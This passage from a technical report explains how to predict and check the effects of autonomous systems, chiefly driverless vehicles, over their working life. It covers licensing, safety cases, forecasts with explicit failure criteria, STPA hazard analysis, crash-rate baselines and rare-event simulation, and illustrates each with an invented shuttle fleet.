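# Predicting and checking the effects of autonomous systems throughout their working life

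## What qualification is, and why a final test cannot settle it

Qualification is the process of showing whoever must accept a system that it is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. Satellites, lifts and pacemakers all go through some form of it. For most such products, qualification ends once the maker has tested a finished design and an authority has approved it. The factory then makes copies of that design.

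An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in a changing environment without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless cars and some drones, medical devices and software agents. They are harder to qualify than other systems, mainly because nobody can list in advance the situations they will meet, and because their makers keep replacing the software after approval. A pass in the final test applies only to the software version tested, in the conditions the testers tried.

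The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, issued in April 2021, uses "autonomy" as roboticists do. An autonomous machine works independently of any other agent, computing and then performing non-trivial actions in changing surroundings, within a specification that people wrote. The word "chooses" therefore does not imply that the machine has a will. Ebert and Weyrich (2019), in an overview of testing methods for engineers, contrast autonomous systems with automated ones, which follow a fixed sequence of actions. For example, a lift is automated, while a shuttle bus that computes its own way past a parked van is autonomous.

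### How a conventional product earns approval

Industries use the vocabulary differently. NASA is a good place to start, because its engineering guidance keeps apart several steps that others run together.

In verification, engineers check whether the product conforms to its written requirements. In validation, they check whether it does what the customer intended in the place they will use it. A pump that delivers the specified flow passes verification but fails validation if that flow is too small for the building. Engineers can verify a product by calculation, inspection, simple demonstration or a test with instruments. Testing costs the most and yields data only at discrete points under controlled conditions.

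In acceptance, each unit that leaves the factory goes through a smaller set of checks to show that its workmanship matches the approved design. Certification is an audit in which an authority receives the evidence and approves the design. The authority is usually independent, though *Validation and Verification Terminology* (Muller, 2025) notes that an agency can also accredit a company to certify its own work.

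NASA uses "qualification" more narrowly than this report does. For NASA, it means running part of the verification programme at the extremes of the expected environment, to show that the design works there with margin. Testing at the extremes is efficient because hardware is mostly predictable between them. If a bracket holds at minus 40 degrees and at plus 80, an engineer can usually assume it holds at 20. NASA's engineers qualify a design once, however many units follow, "as long as the design doesn't change".

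Qualification depends heavily on that condition and on others that usually go unstated. The tests must represent the conditions of use, and the requirements must be complete enough to test against. After approval, the design and the system's environment must stay the same.

### Where the assumptions break

In an invented example, twenty driverless shuttles carry passengers around one town. Each drives about 150 kilometres a day on 333 days of the year, or roughly 50,000 kilometres a year per shuttle and a million for the fleet. The operator has approval to run them on mapped town streets at up to 40 kilometres per hour, from six in the morning to ten at night, when there is no snow or ice. These limits form the operational design domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) in which the system is meant to work. The shuttles run version 1.0, where a version is one fixed configuration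 of software, learned parameters and hardware. Before approval, version 1.0 drove 20,000 kilometres in the town with a safety driver aboard and was tested on a track and in simulation.

A scenario is a short sequence of events that the system must handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Suppose that in this invented town this happens once every 2,000 kilometres. That rate is the scenario's exposure, which can also be stated per hour or per task. The test drive then contained about ten such encounters. If version 1.0 brakes too late in one encounter out of a hundred, the chance that it brakes in time in all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so the defect will most likely not show. In service the fleet meets the same scenario 500 times a year, and the operator should expect about five late brakings in the first year.

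A competent tester would stage the scenario a thousand times on the track, but staging works only for scenarios that somebody thought of. Simulation has the same limit, according to Ebert and Weyrich, because it covers only known scenarios drawn from incomplete collections. Driving in real traffic is the most realistic test, but most of the data it produces is redundant, and nobody can say how much of the possible traffic it covered. A single stereo camera produces 100 gigabytes per kilometre, nearly all of it presumably uneventful. An operational design domain reduces the number of possible situations, but even an ordinary dry street at 40 kilometres per hour allows endless arrangements of people, vans and dogs.

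*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) argues that autonomous systems are harder to qualify because testers have more to show. A conventional machine only has to execute commands faithfully, while an autonomous system must also, in time, "dependably command itself", often among other people and machines that are adapting too. The paper, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, acknowledges that unpredictable environments and an explosion of possible states are problems for ordinary software too, but autonomy makes both worse.

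Another problem is that the specification is often incomplete. Many autonomous systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting millions of parameters to examples. Engineers use these components where they cannot write down the rule, which leaves verification with much less to check against. Nobody has a complete written requirement for "recognise a pedestrian", for example. Engineers also often leave out requirements they could write down. Ebert and Weyrich observe that requirements about what must not happen, including safety requirements, typically stay implicit. Testing at the extremes is also less reliable, because nothing guarantees that a learned component behaves smoothly between the tested points. A camera system that copes with heavy rain and with low sun may still fail on a wet road in mild weather.

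Makers deliberately change a system's design after approval, although a final test assumes that the design is frozen. They send software updates to vehicles over the air, and each change can invalidate the argument on which approval rested. Tate and colleagues describe the "double effort" of making a change and then licensing the result. Some systems also keep learning in service, so they change even without an update. In the companion volume to the 2016 paper by Tate and colleagues, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki warn that such a system is unlikely to keep the performance and limits it had when an authority first certified it.

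Forbidding changes would restore the old method, but it would also leave every known fault and security hole in place. Ebert and Weyrich instead expect that safety-critical vehicles and factories may one day have to stay switched off until they have the latest software. They conclude that testing has to be part of every phase of a product's life.

Even a frozen version's performance can change over time, because the conditions it works in change. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists sensor wear, new regulations and changing patterns of use alongside updates. In the invented town, a school opens a new gate onto the shuttle route, and pedestrians now step out from behind vans once every 500 kilometres. The fleet meets this scenario 2,000 times a year, and the expected number of late brakings rises from five to twenty,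 although the code has not changed. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in the evidence and the mix met in use.

### What counts as an effect

The operator would want to predict more than late braking. The Defence Ethics Committee quotes a broad definition of an effect as a "change to the behaviour or physical state of a system or its ...", whether caused by an action or something else. The committee had weapons in mind, and its examples range from intelligence and hindrance to destruction. Adapted to autonomous systems generally, the definition covers any change in the state or behaviour of people, things or other systems that results from what the system does.

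The definition covers both good and bad effects. An operator who forecasts only accidents has no way to notice if the shuttles are safe but useless.

Most regulators still look first at harm to people. In the invented fleet, this includes injuries to pedestrians and to standing passengers who fall when a shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag. Disruption of services is easier to miss. A shuttle that blocks the fire station's exit may cause the most serious effect of the year without leaving a collision on record.

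Other people also adjust to the shuttles. Drivers in the town learn that the shuttles always give way, and begin to pull out in front of them. Such changes make forecasting harder because they alter the exposures on which the rest of the forecast depends. A few weeks of test driving, while the shuttles are new to the town and a safety driver is in plain view, is a poor guide to how people will treat them two years later.

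Some effects appear only when many systems are in use. One shuttle that halts when its mobile connection drops is a nuisance, but if all twenty depend on the same network, they could halt together and block the main street. Testing a single vehicle, however many times, would not reveal this unless somebody asked what the vehicles had in common.

### From a final test to a licence

In a 2016 paper, Tate and colleagues proposed treating an autonomous system somewhat like a human driver. A driving licence means that an authority has seen enough evidence to permit its holder to drive certain vehicles on certain roads, not that the holder will never crash. A bus or a motorcycle needs a separate licence. A military system would likewise get a licence for stated missions in stated environments, and the licence would widen as evidence came in. Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its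 own flight path and has trouble with wind. Its first licence covers light winds over flat ground. Later licences add either stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both, and general operation comes last.

Each licence rests on what the paper calls dependability cases. A dependability case consists of an explicit claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. It generalises the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

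The paper relies on a "normative oracle" to produce evidence without a complete specification. This is any independent standard for scoring what the system did, and it needn't contain the right answer in advance. For example, choosing a good path over rough terrain is difficult, but anyone can score getting stuck as a bad outcome. Some of these checks can run on board during operation, as run-time monitoring, and a growing mismatch between the standard and the system's decisions could trigger a recall of the unit. For systems that learn, the authority would repeat the tests at intervals, after particular events, or both. If a repeat test supports only a narrower licence, the operator may be able to reset the system to the state in which it first entered service. The paper concludes that in practice there may be no "end of test phase".

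The analogy with drivers is weak because a short road test supports far less confidence in a machine than in a person. An examiner can pass a seventeen-year-old after a short drive because human applicants share knowledge that nobody needs to test, such as what a child is and that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. A machine doesn't bring that knowledge to the test. Wrongly passing a machine can also put more bad drivers on the road than wrongly passing a person, because every shuttle in a fleet has the same flaw.

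Monitors can hide the faults they handle. The paper's example is the Boeing 787, whose software contained a routine to deal with misaligned data packets in the aircraft's transponder system. The developers had set no standard for that routine and did not watch it during testing, so they did not know how often packets arrived misaligned or how long recovery took. Tate and colleagues offered an untested framework, and judged that testing methods in 2016 were not good enough to field autonomous systems that learn.

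Ten years later, duties that last for a system's whole life have entered official rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the requirements approved in June oblige manufacturers to run audited safety management over the full life cycle and to keep monitoring performance after deployment. However, the regulation under the UN's 1958 vehicle treaty is still in the six-month objection period that the United Nations (2026) opened on 30 July. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March, explained that they rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and reporting from service, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. For weapons, the original text of the French committee's opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), had recommended validation both before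 service and throughout the life cycle.

Practice lags behind the rules. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving still described the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### The working loop

Put to work, the lifelong approach is a loop of six steps: state, forecast, release, observe, compare, change.

The invented operator begins by stating the effects it expects, wanted and unwanted, in terms that could later prove false. It then makes a numerical forecast, such as two late brakings for pedestrians in a year of full service, assuming 500 encounters and a failure rate of one in 250. The evidence for such a forecast is always thin at the start. One way to avoid overstating it is conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor takes the few prior beliefs they can defend and reports the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs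 and the data.

Release then happens in steps, perhaps with two shuttles running with an attendant aboard before all twenty run without one. Observation means in-service monitoring, which is collecting and reporting what the deployed system does so that people can check forecasts and claims. The count of late brakings becomes a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold shows that the claim may be false.

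Suppose the shuttles have failed five times after a year. If they met 500 pedestrians stepping out, they handle the scenario worse than forecast, and the software needs work. If they met 1,250, they failed at the forecast rate of one in 250 encounters, but met more pedestrians stepping out than expected. Changing the route might then help more than changing the software. An operator who logged only the failures cannot tell these cases apart. The five failures may also be bad luck, since with a true average of two a year, chance alone gives five or more in about one year out of nineteen.

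Whatever the diagnosis, the operator will probably change something and release version 1.1, but the million kilometres of experience so far all come from version 1.0. If none of that experience counts, the operator has to return to the test track after every repair, and repairs become too expensive to make. Counting all of it would credit any new version with results from an earlier one.

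## Writing down the expected effects before release

A testable forecast has eight parts: the effect, the conditions, the version, the exposure, the comparison baseline, the time horizon, the uncertainty, and the result that would count as failure. An operator that says its shuttles should be safe has not made a forecast, because no result would contradict the statement. Leaving out even one part lets the operator explain away a bad year. If the forecast doesn't specify the version, for example, the operator can blame collisions on software it has since replaced. The forecast also needs to state the exposure, because three collisions could be a good result or a terrible one depending on how far the fleet drove.

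*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, describes roughly this practice at the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Before a release, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity, for a stated vehicle and software configuration, operational design domain, set of places and fleet size. It sets its targets before each evaluation and later compares the predictions with what happens on the road. It also predicts delays to other road users and the number of stranded vehicles. The paper does not give the targets, so readers cannot judge from the paper how strict they are.

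Somebody must also be able to count the effect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers would most like to know how often the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, but it cannot measure this directly while driving, so they have to use proxies such as the detection software's own uncertainty estimates, the weather and the time of day. A forecast of late brakings or injuries is easier to check than a forecast of missed detections.

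### Finding the effects

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by listing a machine's components, asking how each could fail and combining the probabilities. This method misses accidents in which no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, which stopped the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

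The car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctioning electronics and another, ISO 21448, for systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*).

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the handbook's method, covers both by treating safety as a control problem. The invented shuttle's braking function can illustrate STPA's four steps.

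The analysts start by listing losses, meaning anything that an affected party would find unacceptable. For the shuttle, these might be injury, damage, loss of the bus service and delay to emergency vehicles. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Examples are "the shuttle is too close to a person to stop in time" and "the shuttle slows so sharply that standing passengers fall". A child running into the road is not a hazard by this definition, because the operator cannot control it. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the hazards are meant to define what unsafe means. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the shuttle must always be able to stop short of a person in its path".

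Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. A remote supervisor can halt the shuttle. The driving software commands the brakes and receives data from cameras and wheel sensors. It also keeps a model of the street, with the position and speed of each road user it has detected.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could cause a hazard. The handbook gives four ways, which for the brake command might look like this:

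- **Missing:** the software does not command braking when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.
- **Given when it should not be:** the software commands hard braking for a plastic bag while passengers are standing.
- **Badly timed:** the software commands braking only once the pedestrian is in the middle of the lane.
- **Too short or too long:** the software releases the brakes after one child has crossed, while a second is still in the road.

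The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. Perhaps the van hid the pedestrian for a second and the software deleted her from its model of the street. The analysts also look for cases where the command is right but the shuttle does not carry it out properly, for instance because wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied the method to a fully automated car and identified 27 unsafe control actions.

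Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that in comparisons it found every scenario the older methods found, and many more. The list of scenarios still depends on who draws it up. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal pattern for the last step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. It gives the operator a list of effects worth forecasting but doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

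The effects that analysts write down depend heavily on whom they ask. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, the experts who reviewed the findings included the UK aviation regulator, operators, air navigation providers and helicopter pilots. The pilots were a good choice because they would share the air with the taxis without using them. But the study names only professional groups, and people who live under the flight paths might add noise to the list of losses.

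In the invented town, the operator should talk to the fire crew, cyclists, parents at the school and blind residents, most of whom may never ride a shuttle. The fire crew would mention their exit at the first meeting. These people are more likely to identify effects than to estimate how often they will occur. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, describes six public workshops in which people tended to define good driving by behaviour rather than statistics.

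### The safety case and its assumptions

The operator now has a list of effects, and must explain why it believes that each will stay within bounds. That explanation is the safety case. A small piece of one, with invented results, could concern snow, which lies outside the shuttles' operational design domain but can start in the middle of a trip:

- **Claim:** a shuttle poses no unreasonable risk when snow begins during a trip.
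- **Argument:** the risk stays acceptable if the shuttle recognises the snow, treats it as outside its domain and then stops in a safe place.
- **Evidence:** in 200 staged runs with artificial snow, version 1.0 recognised the snow in 198 and stopped safely in all of those.
- **Assumption:** the road still grips for the two minutes that a safe stop takes.

The assumption is the weakest part. A night of freezing rain would make it false without changing the test results. People often leave such assumptions unwritten because they seem too obvious to state, and then nobody checks whether they are still true.

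The example adapts one by Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, about automated trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snowfall. Their general template had claims about recognising the conditions and classifying them as outside the domain, but they had to add the claim that the truck then stops.

In the experience of Loba and colleagues, many car makers write the safety case at the end of development. They then risk building the argument around whatever evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues instead propose a life cycle with three phases. In "baselining", the maker starts from a general template. In "evolution", it revises the argument as the design takes shape. In "continuous maintenance", after release, it checks the argument's assumptions against service data and changes the argument where the assumptions fail.

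A safety case written this way covers later releases as well as the tested one. It might claim that "no version will carry passengers until it has repeated the snow runs, and the operator will suspend service on snowy days if shuttles miss more than one snowfall in fifty", whereas "Version 1.0 stopped safely in 198 of 200 runs" describes only past tests. The claim about later releases is about the operator's conduct, because nobody can test software that does not exist yet. The missed-snowfall rate would be a safety performance indicator. Waymo similarly argues in its safety case that consistent use of its review methods will keep each release acceptably safe. But a well-run review can still approve a bad version, so every version also needs its own forecast.

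### Choosing the baseline

Most people want the shuttles to be "safer than a human driver", but that can mean several things. The Law Commissions, which advised on Britain's legislation, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the first standard and also requires the safety principles to aim at safer roads overall. The consultation on the principles closed in September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

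*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo vehicles with the average human driver. From 2021 to 2024, the Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, counting only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. This is strong evidence that the vehicles crash less often than the average driver, but Teoh and colleagues note that how well a human could drive is a different question.

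The size of the advantage also depends on where the human baseline comes from. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of 1.56 was 35 percent below that of local drivers. The same rate would be 62 percent below the human average for all the cities studied. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that EU rules tie the human baseline to the system's operational design domain, but UN Regulation 157 does not.

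An overall figure can also hide a higher risk to one group. The draft British principles say that automated vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate. The difference is based on three crashes and could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't show an improvement for cyclists.

The comparison also depends on which crashes count. Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2018 that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). They relied on 42 collision reports from California, where companies had to report damage of any amount, whereas human drivers seldom report a scratched bumper to the police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a human rate of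 one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is sixteen times the police-reported figure in Teoh and colleagues' study. A fleet with ten crashes per million miles would look safer than human drivers at that rate, but less safe if compared with the police-reported figure.

Injury counts can also mislead, because driverless cars often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among the more severe crashes it examined, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless-car crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28 percent to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. The bias may be reversed for the invented shuttles, since a full shuttle carries more people who could be hurt than a car does.

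The previous version is also a useful baseline, because a release can perform better than the average driver and still be worse than the software it replaces. Waymo checks each release against earlier ones.

### A complete forecast for the shuttles

The invented operator uses simulation and scenario tests to forecast two injury collisions per million kilometres in the declared domain during the first year. All the rates below are invented, and are higher than the American rates to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

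| Part | The operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Collisions in which anyone, inside or outside the shuttle, needs medical treatment, whoever is at fault |
| Conditions | Mapped town streets, up to 40 km/h, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., no snow or ice; a collision in unexpected snow still counts |
| Version | 1.0; any later version needs its own forecast |
| Exposure | One million kilometres by twenty shuttles, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van about once every 2,000 km |
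| Baseline | On the same streets, counted the same way: 3 per million km for average drivers, 1.5 for careful ones |
| Time horizon | The first twelve months of full service |
| Uncertainty | Best estimate 2; about 90 percent confidence in a count from 0 to 4, allowing for luck and for doubt about the true rate |
| Failure | Five or more such collisions |

The forecast also assumes that other drivers will behave as they did during the trial, and that the operator will maintain the brakes and sensors and hear about every injury. A false assumption may explain a bad result, but the result should still count, because otherwise the assumptions could be used to excuse bad results.

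At two collisions per million kilometres, the shuttles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. A council that wants fewer injuries than today would welcome this forecast, but a regulator who demands a careful driver's record would refuse approval.

Now suppose the operator had written only "In normal conditions, we expect injuries to be rare and the service to be safer than human drivers." In the first year, there are seven injury collisions. Two happened in heavy rain, which the operator does not consider normal, three were the fault of other drivers, and in another a passenger only sprained a wrist. The operator could exclude these six and call the remaining one rare. No number of collisions would force the operator to admit a mistake, whereas under the full forecast all seven count and it has failed.

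### The charge of false precision

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows such a rate before the service starts, and that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner's lithium-ion batteries, for which the manufacturer had calculated one venting in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas also object to failure probabilities in principle, because they assume that failures happen at random, and software does not fail that way.

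The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for its draft principles because early deployments would be too small for statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable, and the outcome would not be known at the time of authorisation. In the shuttle example, if the true rate were three a year, no better than the average driver's, the count would still stay below five in about eight years out of ten. One quiet year therefore cannot show that the shuttles do better than the average driver. Waymo has far more data, but even it does not try to combine all its risks into one figure, which Favarò and colleagues say is not currently achievable.

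These are good reasons not to make a number the only condition for approval, but weaker reasons not to write one down. The department objects to a pass mark that a vehicle must meet before service, whereas a forecast is written so that people can check it afterwards. Even if the software is deterministic, the traffic it meets is not, so a fixed version can have a failure rate, though only for a given mix of encounters. The battery estimate was badly wrong, but people could see that within a fortnight, whereas a prediction that "battery failures will be extremely rare" might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

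Forecasting a range is more honest than forecasting a single figure, and the operator can correct the range as the vehicles cover more kilometres. But the operator can also abuse a range by making it too wide. A forecast of "between zero and fifty injury collisions" is almost as hard to refute as a vague statement without numbers. Whoever must accept the system should therefore ask, before release, which plausible results fall outside the range.

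## Forecasting effects from simulation and scenario tests

To forecast two injury collisions per million kilometres, the invented operator lists the scenarios its shuttles will meet, estimates how often each occurs, and tests how often each ends in injury. It then multiplies and adds:

expected harm rate = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of harm in that scenario)

With invented figures, the sum for a million kilometres looks like this:

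| Scenario | Exposure | Probability of an injury collision | Expected injury collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 2,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.8 |
| Passing roadworks | 700 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The 2,000 pedestrians include the 500 who step out from behind a van. The forecast rate is one late braking in 250 encounters. If one in ten late brakings injures somebody, the probability of injury is 4 in 10,000 per encounter.

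Roadworks account for just over one in a thousand encounters but more than a third of the expected harm. If the water company digs up streets across the town and roadworks become three times as common, the expected harm from them rises to 2.1 per million kilometres and the total to 3.4. This distribution shift alone would make the shuttles more dangerous than the average driver, whose rate is 3.

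*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) uses the same sum but also multiplies by injury severity. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate limit for each level of severity, so that a large number of minor injuries cannot obscure a death.

The sum is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap and none are missing. For example, a pedestrian who steps out at roadworks must be counted only once. The uncertainties also accumulate. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain that if an assessor has 95 percent confidence in an upper limit for the exposure and 95 percent in one for the probability of harm, the assessor can have at least 90 percent confidence in the product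 of the two limits. The shuttle table contains six estimates, so by the same reasoning six limits at 95 percent guarantee only 70 percent confidence in the total.

### Where scenarios and exposures come from

Driving logs are the best source of exposures because they include the uneventful kilometres. In its 20,000-kilometre trial, the operator would expect to pass roadworks 14 times. If it counts exactly 14, the true exposure could still be anywhere from about 380 to 1,170 per million kilometres because of chance alone, so the roadworks term could be between 0.4 and 1.2. The range would be wider if the encounters were not independent, for example if all 14 were at the same roadworks.

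Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, took exposures from recordings of human drivers, sorting each moment of driving by place (junction or open road), speed (above or below 15 metres per second) and whether the driver was braking. They then modelled an automated car that overlooks one hazard in a thousand. After 9,100 hours, its chance of a serious accident was about one in a thousand. Overlooking hazards did more damage on the open road than at junctions at high speed, and the reverse at low speed. Developers can use the approach to see which improvements would help most, but some of its inputs rest on very little data. For example, the rate at which drivers begin to brake while crossing a junction at high speed comes from two observations.

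Exposures measured with human drivers may also be wrong for an automated vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to an earlier study by de Gelder and colleagues, in which experienced drivers followed a set route. How an automated vehicle drives partly determines which situations it meets and how often. If the shuttles leave longer gaps than human drivers do, more cars will cut in front of them. The operator can start with human data, but should replace it with the shuttles' own logs once it has enough of them.

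Crash records contain the rare situations that a short trial misses. They show how people get hurt, but not how often the same situation ended harmlessly, so they can't give the probability of harm. Experts can add unrecorded scenarios, for instance through the hazard analysis described earlier, but their estimates of how often these occur are usually rough.

Software can also generate dangerous scenarios, but they are not always believable. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes simulated drivers who stay aggressive throughout, never attempt an emergency stop, or make their cars move in ways that no real car can. Its method looks up real crashes that began in similar circumstances and uses them to guide the simulation. The simulated crash then has four stages: a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, reacts and collides.

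Organisations usually collect scenarios in one region and in their own format. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that let a tester search several organisations' databases at once. This gives the tester more scenarios, but somebody still has to check whether the resulting set represents the streets where the vehicle will drive.

### Measuring whether the tests resemble real use

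Suppose 60 percent of the operator's tests are in dry daylight, 20 percent in rain and 20 percent in the dark, while the real shares in the town are 50, 30 and 20. One measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Here it is (10 + 10 + 0) / 2 = 10 percentage points, so the tests over- or under-represent any combination of these conditions by at most 10 points. The distance ranges from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 100, when they have no conditions in common.

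Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reports the distance as a range. The assessor starts with a guess at the shares and gives a range for how many observations the guess is worth, such as 5 to 20. Combining the guess with the real observations gives one estimate of the shares for each end of that range, and these estimates give a smallest and a largest distance. A wide gap between the two distances means the assessor needs more road data.

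In a worked example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combined weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed into 32 categories. They built a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately over-represented hard conditions, yet found a mismatch of less than half a percentage point between the suite and estimated real use. This match is too close to be informative. The reported distances grow with the weight of the initial guess just as they would if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios had served as the observations of real use. In that case, the calculation largely compares the suite with itself. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not that any real suite is representative. The researchers acknowledge that suites and estimates of real use often come from the same limited data, which can hide a shared bias.

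The choice of categories matters as much as the distance. A test suite can have the right proportions of rain and darkness but no rainy nights, so the assessor has to compare combinations of conditions. Even then, two suites with the same share of "rain, town, daytime" scenarios may differ completely in where the pedestrians are.

A representative test suite isn't always desirable. Most real driving is easy, so a tester with a limited budget will want a higher share of hard cases than occurs on the road. The tester can then correct the results for this overrepresentation if they know how large it is.

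### Simulating rare events

Plain Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest kind, draws each situation as often as it occurs in reality. It is slow when harm is rare, because the number of runs needed to see an event once grows as 1/p, where p is the event's probability (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026).

Estimating a small probability p of injury per run takes many simulated runs. In n runs the operator expects np injuries, and chance typically shifts the count by about the square root of np. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 injuries. If a junction crossing causes an injury one time in a million, the operator needs to simulate about 100 million crossings.

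Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations commoner and then corrects for having done so. Suppose, in the invented town, that another driver fails to give way at one crossing in 10,000, and that one such failure in 100 injures somebody. Together these give the rate of one in a million. The operator could proceed as follows:

1. It makes drivers who fail to give way a thousand times commoner, so that they appear at one simulated crossing in ten.
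2. It runs 100,000 crossings. About 10,000 contain such a driver, and about 100 end in injury.
3. It gives each injury a weight, which is the probability of that run in reality divided by its probability in the simulation. Here the weight is 1/1,000.
4. It adds the weights and divides by the number of runs. A hundred injuries at 1/1,000 each make 0.1, and 0.1 divided by 100,000 is one in a million.

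The operator still records 100 injuries, and so still has a 10 percent error, but with a thousandth of the runs. This reduction assumes that all the injuries have the same weight. In practice the weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the sum, so the operator needs more runs.

Besides wasting time, a badly chosen exaggeration can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the true injury rate at junctions is two in a million, because accidents involving a cyclist hidden by a bus are as common as the first kind. The operator has not thought of the cyclist, so the simulation leaves that accident at roughly its natural frequency. In 100,000 runs, there is about a nine in ten chance that it never appears. The operator then reports one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. If a cyclist accident does appear, its weight is about 1 rather than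 1/1,000, and the estimate jumps to about twelve in a million. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions of the study, but nobody repeats it often enough for these errors to average out.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that, in general, sampling that misses an important region of failures can give an estimate that is too low with a reported error that looks small. Running the simulation until the error settles does not prevent this. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that a simulation will probably pass the usual check, which estimates the variance from the same runs, after a number of runs unrelated to the problem's difficulty. It is sensible to reserve some runs for plain simulation and for several different exaggerations, and to treat a single unexpectedly large weight as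 a warning rather than an outlier.

Testers can also search for failures without measuring their rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck while another vehicle cut in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 plain runs, but that rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only collision rates above about one in 670.

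Two guided searches then found collisions. One used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to look for errors that would cause a crash. Of its 300 test runs, 95 percent ended in a collision, but it tended to repeat the same pattern of failure. The other learned to generate a range of dangerous errors. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more likely to occur in reality. Judged by the truck's braking limits, four of the nine were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner.

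These percentages are not forecasts, because the searches were meant to produce crashes and Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit on sensor error instead of measuring it. The operator can use such a search to find the hidden cyclist, and then use importance sampling to estimate how much the cyclist adds to the risk of a crash.

### A test of a complete driving system

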